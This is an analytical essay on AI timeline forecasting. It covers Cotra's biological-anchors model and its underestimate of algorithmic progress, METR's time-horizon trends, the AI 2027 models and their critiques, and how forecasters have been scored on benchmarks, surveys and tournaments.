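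The model's probability of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the median to about 2040. Cotra had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative" and now thought training on tasks with quick feedback might be enough.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

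The most advanced AI system of 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, took about 10²³ operations to train. If a transformative model needs 10³⁵, slightly more than Cotra's medium-horizon estimate, the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. When effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the wait is:

> years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

According to Alexander's post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data show that it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's rate equals 0.556 orders of magnitude a year, which gives a wait of 21.6 years and a date of about 2042. Epoch's rate equals 1.029 orders of magnitude a year, which gives a wait of 11.7 years and a date of about 2032.

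Constant growth is a simplification. Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year until then and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, the gap would close around 2049, near her published median. Actual growth will probably slow too. Companies have been raising their spending on training about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed by one that costs $98 billion in five years. If the amount of computation companies can buy stops growing in 2030 but algorithms still improve threefold a year, a gap that had been closing at 10.7-fold a year would close around 2034, two years later than under constant growth. The delay would be longer if researchers need more computation to find better algorithms.

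The same formula shows how much the choice of anchor matters.

| Anchor | Gap from GPT-3, in orders of magnitude | Wait from 2020 at 3.6-fold growth | Wait at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 9 years | 5 years |
| Short horizon | 9 | 16 years | 9 years |
| Genome | 10 | 18 years | 10 years |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 21 years | 11 years |
| Long horizon | 14 | 25 years | 14 years |
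| Evolution | 18 | 32 years | 17 years |

The evolution anchor requires ten trillion times as much computation as the lifetime anchor, but at the faster growth rate it is reached only about 13 years later. Fast growth therefore reduces the requirement's effect on the date, though the requirement still matters. Alexander notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor, which is in the middle of the range, gives almost the same date as Cotra's, because the high and low anchors balance. Keeping only the low anchors gives a much earlier date. Daniel Kokotajlo replaced Cotra's requirement with one he considered reasonable, left her other inputs unchanged, and got a median of about 2030.

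Sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time and records how far the answer moves, can also show how a model's date depends on who supplies the inputs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants forecast the price of computation, spending on training and progress in algorithms. With their figures and Cotra's own estimate of the computation required, her model gives a median of about 2090. These forecasts can be checked long before then, and one has already proved too low. The median participant expected the most expensive training run by 2030 to cost $100 million, but GPT-4 had passed that figure by 2023.

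### Finding the error

Alexander relied on John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but she did not account for companies running each training session for longer. Her large mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient.

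Dividing her total of 3.6 by 1.3 for algorithms implies that raw computation grows about 2.8-fold a year. It actually grew 3.6-fold, which matches her total only by coincidence. Correcting only the algorithmic figure, to 3.0, makes effective compute grow 8.3-fold a year (2.8 × 3.0, before rounding) and cuts the wait for twelve orders of magnitude from 21.6 years to about 13. Correcting raw computation as well shortens the wait by little more than another year.

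Cotra had warned that she'd spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. If she had kept the 16 months, the wait would still have been 18 years. The bigger problem was that the study measured progress on a task that had become easy. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

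Alexander says that with Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's extended version of the model predicts AGI in 2030. But in Crox's calculation, faster growth alone only moved the date for automating the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation required by nearly four orders of magnitude, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Both changes together gave late 2028, and his average across several scenarios was 2030. The growth rates come from data, but the 2.5% estimate, which accounts for about half of the shift, is largely a judgement.

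Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had noticed a related weakness two years after Cotra's report. Cotra entered single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, which made her distribution too narrow. Someone who considers 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth equally likely should give a 50% chance that twelve orders of magnitude take only 11.7 years, but entering 3.6 alone rules that out. Cotra's model put less than 10% probability on dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

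### Yudkowsky's objection and the case for publishing

Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method in 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. In outline, he argues:

1. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI takes at that level of knowledge.
2. Forecasters can graph computing power. Knowledge is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power AGI takes at each level of it.
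3. Ignorance of any one of these is enough to invalidate the date.

Cotra's model includes better algorithms, but Yudkowsky didn't think a steady rate could represent them. He expected researchers to find a different approach that needed less computing power, rather than run the same approach faster. If the computing power required halves every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, researchers in 2006 should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power. He found that absurd, because in 2006 they had barely begun to train networks with more than a few layers.

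This was a good test, and it identified the input that later turned out to be wrong. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would improve about 14-million-fold over 15 years instead of 50-fold. But that difference is also a reason to replace Cotra's rate with a faster one, which anyone using her model can do.

Yudkowsky also noted that a report from 2020 with a median of 2050 fits an old joke that AI forecasters always say thirty years. Some critics go further and think Cotra may have chosen her inputs to produce a respectable date, so that if she had used a faster rate of progress in algorithms, she would have adjusted another input to compensate. They point out that in 2022 she moved her median in the same direction as general opinion, and that she attributed the change largely to further thought and discussion rather than to events. Alexander doubts that she chose her inputs this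 way, because she had only one suitable study of algorithms to work from and got most of the other inputs about right.

Alexander also thinks Cotra has so far been more right than Yudkowsky about method, because companies are still improving AI by training neural networks with more computation. One of his critics replies that the "reasoning" models introduced in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, were the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. The critic estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken a hundred times as much as the one before, and says progress sped up anyway. Alexander considers this change a kink in the trend, too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

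The critic's objection to the evolution anchor is stronger. Nearly all the computation in that anchor comes from nematode worms, which had little to do with how human intelligence evolved. Averaging several estimates reduces random error, but it doesn't help if they estimate the wrong quantity. Another anchor may happen to be equally far off in the other direction, but that is a weak defence of using such a strange one.

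Cotra's growth rate was wrong, and Epoch AI's data show by how much. But AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows yet whether her 2050s median was too late, and Alexander judges it by today's opinions.

The case supports publishing a model much more than it supports publishing the model's median. Because Cotra published her inputs, Hobbhahn could question one within two years and Crox could correct it within five. A reader who remembered only "2050" learned none of this and may have planned for the wrong decade. That risk was serious because Open Philanthropy probably had most of the money in AI safety, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors*. The number spread without its caveats despite a request not to circulate the graphics.

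Sometimes a forecast is better without a number. In 2015, one commenter on the dispute had to forecast how much carbon fibre carmakers would buy in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand, so he published the possible paths and how to respond to each instead of an estimate. Cotra's anchors differ by a much larger factor, but the dates they imply differ by decades, a range still narrow enough to help someone choose between a five-year plan and a fifty-year one.

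### What a time horizon measures

Brains are a doubtful guide to how much computation AGI needs, so some forecasters now look at what AI systems can do. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. It has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate changes with the time people need. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

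An AI system's two-hour horizon is a measure of how hard a task is for a person, not of how long the system can run. A system with that horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, and it may also fail some twenty-minute tasks.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the doubling time depends on the period measured. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put it at about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives about three and a half months for 2025 alone. It also reports a big jump at the start of 2026, but that jump depends on an unreliable measurement.

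Even people who follow these figures closely have underestimated how fast they would rise. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. It was then 4 hours 49 minutes, so she expected it to double about every five months. In March, by then working at METR, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

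METR has since reached the limit of what its current tasks can measure. It estimates that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of 16 hours or more, but considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Forecasters who extend the trend from this estimate are therefore starting from a lower bound.

### From 16 hours to a working year

A person works about 167 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. Going from 16 hours to 167 is a 10.4-fold increase, which takes log₂(10.4) = 3.4 doublings. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, which takes 7.0 doublings. The table shows how long each increase would take at several doubling times.

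| Doubling time | Taken from | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 3.5 months | Redwood Research's figure for 2025 | 12 months | 2.0 years |
| 170 days | A rate Redwood Research used in 2025 | 19 months | 3.2 years |
| 196.5 days | METR's trend since 2019 | 22 months | 3.75 years |

Counting from March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview, AI would reach work-month tasks between January 2027 and January 2028, and work-year tasks between late 2027 and the end of 2029.

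The doubling time matters much more here than the starting point. METR found in March that its modelling assumptions had inflated some recent horizons, and a correction lowered them by up to 20%. Lowering the 16-hour estimate by 20% would lengthen the wait by a third of a doubling time, or one to two months. Using the trend since 2019 instead of the one since 2024 adds a year to the wait for a work-month horizon and two years to the wait for a work-year horizon.

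A 50% success rate is also a low standard. At 80% success, METR gave Mythos Preview a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, about a fifth of its horizon at 50%. Starting from this shorter horizon adds 2.4 doublings, which lengthens each wait in the table by 7 to 15 months. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) applied the 170-day doubling time to month-long tasks at 80% success and estimated a wait of four years, until 2029. The same calculation from the newer figure gives 2.7 years, until around the end of 2028. Redwood Research had little confidence in extrapolating so far. Growth in computation will probably slow towards the end of that period, and horizons may start to grow faster than exponentially as AI becomes more general.

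Completing METR tasks that take people a month or a year would not amount to AGI under any common definition, because those tasks are mostly software and the definitions require other abilities too. Software tasks are also unusually easy to check. Suppose an AI system succeeds at month-long tasks half the time and a company lets it make four independent attempts. At least one will succeed 94% of the time. If an automatic test can identify a successful attempt, the company can get reliable work from the system, but if an expert needs a month to judge each attempt, as might happen with a legal strategy, the company gains very little. Redwood Research therefore separates tasks that are easy to verify from the rest, and its most impressive examples are easy to verify.

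Alexander suggests that AI could be transformative with a horizon of less than a year, because few human projects take one person longer than that without a break, and a company can divide most long projects into shorter ones. The AI Futures Project has guessed that AI will begin to improve itself seriously when its horizon is between a few weeks and a few months. If that is right, the work-month could matter more than the work-year, although AGI would still be some way off.

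### AI 2027 and its successors

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read story about AI overtaking human researchers, in April 2025. Eli Lifland and others supported its dates with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmer faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. One version of the model extended METR's time horizons:

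1. Start from the longest horizon at 80% success, then about 15 minutes.
2. Estimate the horizon a superhuman coder would need.
3. Choose how the horizon grows, either at a constant doubling time or with each doubling 10% shorter than the last.
4. Speed up progress as AI begins to help with research.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with different values for each input, and take the median date.

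The other version started with the date when AI would master a research engineering benchmark and added time for the abilities the benchmark doesn't test. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for the model being flawed or incomplete.

The blogger titotal criticized the model in detail two months later in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). He objected mainly to the option in which each doubling takes less time than the last, which he thought had little evidence behind it. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after that takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date less than four years away.

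The starting point then hardly matters, so anyone who chooses this curve has largely fixed the date, whatever METR measures. Going from 15 minutes to 2,000 hours takes 13 doublings, or 34 months on this curve. If AI had started with tasks that take a person one second, about a thousand times shorter, it would need ten more doublings. These would add only seven months, compared with 45 if the doubling time were constant.

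titotal also ran the model backwards and got past horizons that didn't match METR's record. In the benchmark version, he found that the simulation made no use of the curve its authors had fitted to the benchmark scores. He didn't object to rough models as such, but to people treating this one as rigorous and basing major life decisions on it.

Lifland acknowledged that titotal had found real mistakes, and he corrected them. He defended the model's shrinking doubling times by arguing that someone who can complete a ten-year project needs little extra skill to complete a twenty-year one, so later doublings should be easier. For AI ever to match people on projects of any length, its horizon has to grow faster than a constant doubling time allows. He also replied that people have to plan around some date, and that those who ignore the model are only using a less explicit one.

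Horizons have since doubled faster than before, as Lifland's curve predicts. But a single switch from a slower constant rate to a faster one, when reasoning models arrived in 2024, would have produced much the same data so far. The two explanations give very different dates for when horizons will reach a work-year, and METR can't tell which is right until it has longer tasks to test models on.

The group's current model returns to Cotra's structure but drops the comparison with the brain. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. According to the AI Futures Project, METR's time horizons now help to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, and the model then projects when a company will have that much. The table shows how the forecasters'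 own medians have changed. Because the milestones differ, the only meaningful comparisons are between one person's estimates for the same milestone.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Lifland | AGI | 2032 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028, from late 2029 |
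| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, from about 2030 |

In August 2026 the group reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence, because it had improved the model and gathered better evidence. Lifland changed his forecast in July 2025 after corrections to the model, so that change reflects a mistake by the forecasters, not a slowdown in AI. His change in November 2026 was based mainly on METR's report on its stay inside Anthropic, so a reader who doubts the report can discount that change.

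### What a model adds to judgement

When the median date for HLMI in AI Impacts' surveys moved from 2060 to 2047, nobody could say which of the researchers' beliefs had changed. Forecasters who use a model can find out where they disagree. In 2023 Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, brought together Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI to discuss when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

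Kokotajlo and Cotra both reasoned from compute models, so they could trace much of their disagreement to particular inputs. Kokotajlo thought training would take several orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra did. He also expected AI to reach the milestone while existing factories could still supply the chips companies needed to expand. Cotra thought it more likely that companies would first have to wait for new factories, which would slow growth and spread her forecast over more years.

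Erdil disagreed about the model itself. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think Davidson's version had captured most of what mattered. Had he been sure of it, his date for remote jobs would have been close to Cotra's. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Correcting the growth rate would not resolve this doubt, and a median computed from the model leaves it out. A simple remedy is to do as Lifland does and give a personal median alongside the model's, since the gap between them shows how much the forecaster distrusts the model.

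All three did agree that they would move their dates much earlier if an AI system trained on one kind of video game and then quickly learned to play another.

New data won't always make such forecasts more precise. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether the evidence from 2026 should narrow its range of dates, the project replied that it should on average, but that signs of a later date could widen the range. Computation and research staff will probably grow more slowly in later years, so each remaining step would take longer and the probability would spread over more years.

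Sarma and colleagues think trends in computation help predict AI progress because these trends follow from the economics of hardware. They want independent researchers to challenge the assumptions of influential models and compare the predictions with events, as others already do for climate models. So far, bloggers such as titotal and Alexander have done much of this work.

Independent checking matters even more because the models share data. Redwood Research, Cotra and the AI Futures Project have all used METR's horizons, and Crox relied on Epoch AI's growth rates. If performance on METR's software tasks is a poor predictor of performance on other work, several forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. A government that sees the same 2029 estimate from three models should ask how many sets of measurements they used before treating the match as confirmation.

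## Testing forecasters before AGI arrives

Nobody can score a predicted arrival date for AGI until AGI arrives, but the people who give dates also forecast things that happen sooner, such as test scores, company revenues and results in mathematics competitions. Some of those forecasts have now come due. Each year's end also provides a small test of forecasts that spread probability over many years, because AGI either has or hasn't arrived by then. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few settled forecasts to check anyone's calibration, but it does have some, and the same people did not do best on all of them.

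### Scoring a probability

The most common way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The scorer counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts the forecast, and squares the difference, so a lower score is better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
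| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects her best (lowest) score when she states what she believes. Suppose she thinks an event is 40% likely. If she says so, her expected score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. If she says 20% or 60% instead, it is 0.28. If the errors were not squared, her expected score would be 0.48 for saying 40% and 0.40 for saying 0%, so she would do better by pretending to be certain.

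A forecaster's score on a single question is mostly luck. Someone who said 60% about an event that didn't happen may have been right about the odds. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so comparing them is only useful among people who answered the same questions.

### What a year without AGI shows

Suppose one forecaster gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026 and another gave 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the first gave that outcome 60% and the second 95%, so the evidence favours the second by about 1.6 to 1. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should then be about 61% confident that the second has the better forecast. If AGI does arrive by then, the evidence favours the first by 8 to 1.

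This test works best on people who expect AGI very soon. Two forecasters with medians of 2045 and 2090 might give 2027 a 2% and a 1% chance. If 2027 passed without AGI, that would favour the later forecast by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.98. The two could disagree by 45 years for a long time before there was strong evidence against either forecast.

A forecaster can also avoid being tested by attaching a condition to the forecast. In August Lifland and colleagues decided that all their dates would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier notes had implied that they were allowing for deliberate slowdowns, although some of them were not. The condition makes sense for a reader deciding whether to slow AI down. But if 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher and a government has delayed a few data centres, the group will have to say whether the forecast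 failed or never applied. It would be better to decide in advance how much delay would make the forecast inapplicable.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to test people who forecast AI on both near and distant questions began in June 2022. Over four months, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predict threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, along with many nearer-term developments. They worked in teams, revising their forecasts and the written reasons for them in four stages.

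One question asked when "advanced AI" would arrive. The tests were much like those in Metaculus's main question, except that the system had to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of assembling a model car. The answers appear in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| Group | People who answered | Median year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
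| All experts | 23 or 24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

In 2022, the institute couldn't pay people for accurate forecasts about 2060. For long-range questions, it instead paid them for predicting what other participants would forecast, and it gave prizes for good explanations. This method assumes that a careful forecaster expects other careful people to reach the same answer. But if everybody shares a mistake, it rewards people for repeating that mistake.

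Four months of argument changed few forecasters' minds. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' estimates rose by 35%. There were only nine experts, so one person could have caused most of that rise. The disagreement over AI risk involved many more people, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people look for evidence confirming what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them soon.

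Participants had more ordinary explanations. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalls waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. Another doubted that written comment threads could be enough for such complicated subjects. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. So the tournament is weaker evidence than it first appears that the two sides can't persuade each other.

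It also turned up an error that could be found without waiting for the outcomes. In a survey afterwards, the superforecasters' median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% before 2070 but 3% before 2100. Any year before 2070 is also before 2100, so the second probability can't be lower. Of the 80 superforecasters, 78 answered each question, so at least some of them almost certainly contradicted themselves. This may be because the institute had not paid for these answers.

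### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions in the existential risk forecasting tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

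| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. All four outcomes followed from language models improving quickly after 2022, and anyone who foresaw that would have done well on every question. It is therefore safer to treat the results in the table as one surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps two or three to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in their favour, but that would be valid only if the questions were independent.

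The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

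Educated members of the public did far worse than either, scoring about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile. But the typical participant did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow changes, where such rules are hard to beat. The no-change rule is poorly suited to AGI because it would be right every year until the year AGI arrived.

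### Milestones from the researcher surveys

The AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey also estimated when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with events up to June 2023 and was astonished at how well they had done. Their dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The only result outside their 90% intervals was for the video game *Angry Birds*, at which AI still couldn't beat the best human players.

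AI Impacts asked about the same milestones in 2022, and this time the researchers forecast badly. Nine of the milestones had happened by June 2023, all earlier than the median forecast, and researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had happened before anyone answered the survey. An AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet the median researcher in 2022 expected that to happen in 2027. ChatGPT met five more about three months after the survey closed, though researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

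Alexander's explanation is that people who haven't thought much about a problem choose a length of time that sounds right, whatever the year. Between 2016 and 2022, the median shift in researchers' dates was three years. It would have been zero if they always named the same year and six if they always named the same wait. If an event happens in 2023, a researcher who said "about six years" in 2016 looks prescient and one who said it in 2022 looks foolish, but it's possible that neither knew when it would happen.

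Events since 2023 have made the 2016 forecasts look less balanced. The researchers expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best human score was 90. Even allowing for the company having graded its own model, the forecast was about 25 years too late. The researchers also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021. More than three years after that, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot that folded clothes far more slowly than a person. An average over all 32 milestones hides such large errors when they are in opposite directions.

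### Forecasting one year of benchmarks

A more recent test covered a shorter period and drew a less typical group. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

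| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts set the score of 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

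These are good forecasts for a year in which several scores more than doubled. The one clear overestimate may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that found at least 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified have faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A system that solved every problem could therefore still have lost up to 16% of the marks.

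The forecasters were less accurate about what AI would do outside benchmarks. They expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for AI acting on its own. OpenAI raised all three, which gives Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. The average, 0.26, is about what somebody would get by answering 50% every time. Nobody could score a fourth question, about AI's powers of persuasion, because OpenAI deleted that category in April.

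The Forecasting Research Institute's panel faces a similar test this year on METR's time horizons. The record in May was already close to the experts' forecast for December, so they may well prove too cautious again.

### Scenarios and scorecards

The AI Futures Project grades a whole scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing its figures for particular dates with what has happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, estimated that progress on measured quantities had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace.

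The group used that figure to adjust the story's remaining dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to far surpassing people during 2027, which begins 21 months after the story's publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become about 32 (21 / 0.65), so the period starts in December 2027 and ends in mid-2029. The group then moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects computation and staff to grow more slowly in future.

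The 65% figure is less certain than it looks. The group averaged across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of them concern computation, which grew mostly on schedule. METR's time horizons had risen at 66% of the pace shown in the group's original graph, but that graph contained an error. They had risen at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the graph.

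By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90%. They calculated that AI good enough to replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75%, and in early 2028 if it continued at 60%. Part of the apparent acceleration may come from their dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computation predictions for late 2025 from the count. They acknowledged their misses, including a predicted Chinese government drive to merge the country's AI projects, which doesn't seem to have happened.

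The group is grading its own predictions, but it publishes the spreadsheet, so anyone can check the calculations. A bigger limitation is that the predictions tested so far were mostly the easier ones. The scenario's most disputed claim is that AI will speed up its own development enormously once it can do the research, and accurate predictions up to 2026 are only weak evidence for that.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is more sceptical, has kept a record for longer. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel, and he has reviewed them every New Year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) was the seventh review. The next included one section on what he had nearly got wrong and another on what he had failed to foresee.

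Many of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain date. For example, he expected no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Publishing such predictions takes some courage because they can turn out wrong, but they can't be refuted as long as nothing happens. They also don't include probabilities, so nobody can give them a Brier score or compare them fairly with a probability distribution.

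Brooks (2026) retired the long tables in the middle of this year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Few dates were left in them, and many things had gone in directions nobody expected in 2018. He will keep reviewing the three subjects each January, along with five newer predictions that run to 2036. Anyone who asks precise questions about a fast-moving field will face the same problem, because other questions may become more interesting within eight years.

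Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The forecasts didn't include probabilities, so a reader can't tell how well calibrated they were. Getting 48% fully right would show excellent calibration if Benaich was about 50% sure of each forecast, but serious overconfidence if he was 90% sure.

### When a benchmark falls early

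When AI passes a test five years earlier than expected, AGI is not necessarily five years closer. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster thought AGI needed two abilities: solving very hard mathematics problems, which she expected in 2030, and learning a job by doing it, which she expected in 2040. She therefore expected AGI in 2040. If AI then mastered the mathematics in 2025, she could still expect AGI in 2040, because AI would still lack the second ability.

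If the two abilities are mostly unrelated, her date should stay at 2040. But the early result may mean that all AI progress is faster than she thought. The mathematics took three years instead of eight. If she shortens the 18-year wait for the other ability by the same factor, it becomes less than seven years, and AGI arrives around the end of 2028. She can't tell from the result alone whether to move her date by eleven years or leave it unchanged.

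AI systems can also reach benchmark targets early for reasons that have little to do with general ability. Companies train their models to do well on the tests that customers watch, and some test questions leak into the training data. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. Revenue is harder to dismiss this way because customers don't usually pay for test scores. In 2025, revenue grew much faster than even a crowd expecting HLMI by 2030 had forecast.

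### Does short-range skill carry over to AGI?

Some evidence suggests that it does. Experts in Cooke's studies who did well on one set of seed questions tended to do well on others. Specialists forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons kept an advantage over periods as long as 25 years. Alexander cites an analysis of 56 settled Metaculus questions about AI, in which the site's forecasts clearly beat Laplace's rule of succession, though by less than on other subjects. He concludes that such forecasts contain more than zero information, which he admits is a low bar.

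In the tournament, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on the 38 settled questions and how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. Nobody knows yet which long-range answers are right, so accurate forecasters may still be better at long-range questions. But a reader who listened only to the most accurate participants would have heard much the same spread of opinion. The comparison also concerned risks, and the result might be different for forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

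One reason for the missing correlation is probably that people who disagree about the distant future often agree about next year. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. In the 2025 survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, though very slightly worse. The early group did forecast higher benchmark scores, but some forecasters disagree about how much benchmarks matter rather than about the scores themselves. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, can expect similar scores next year while their AGI forecasts differ by decades.

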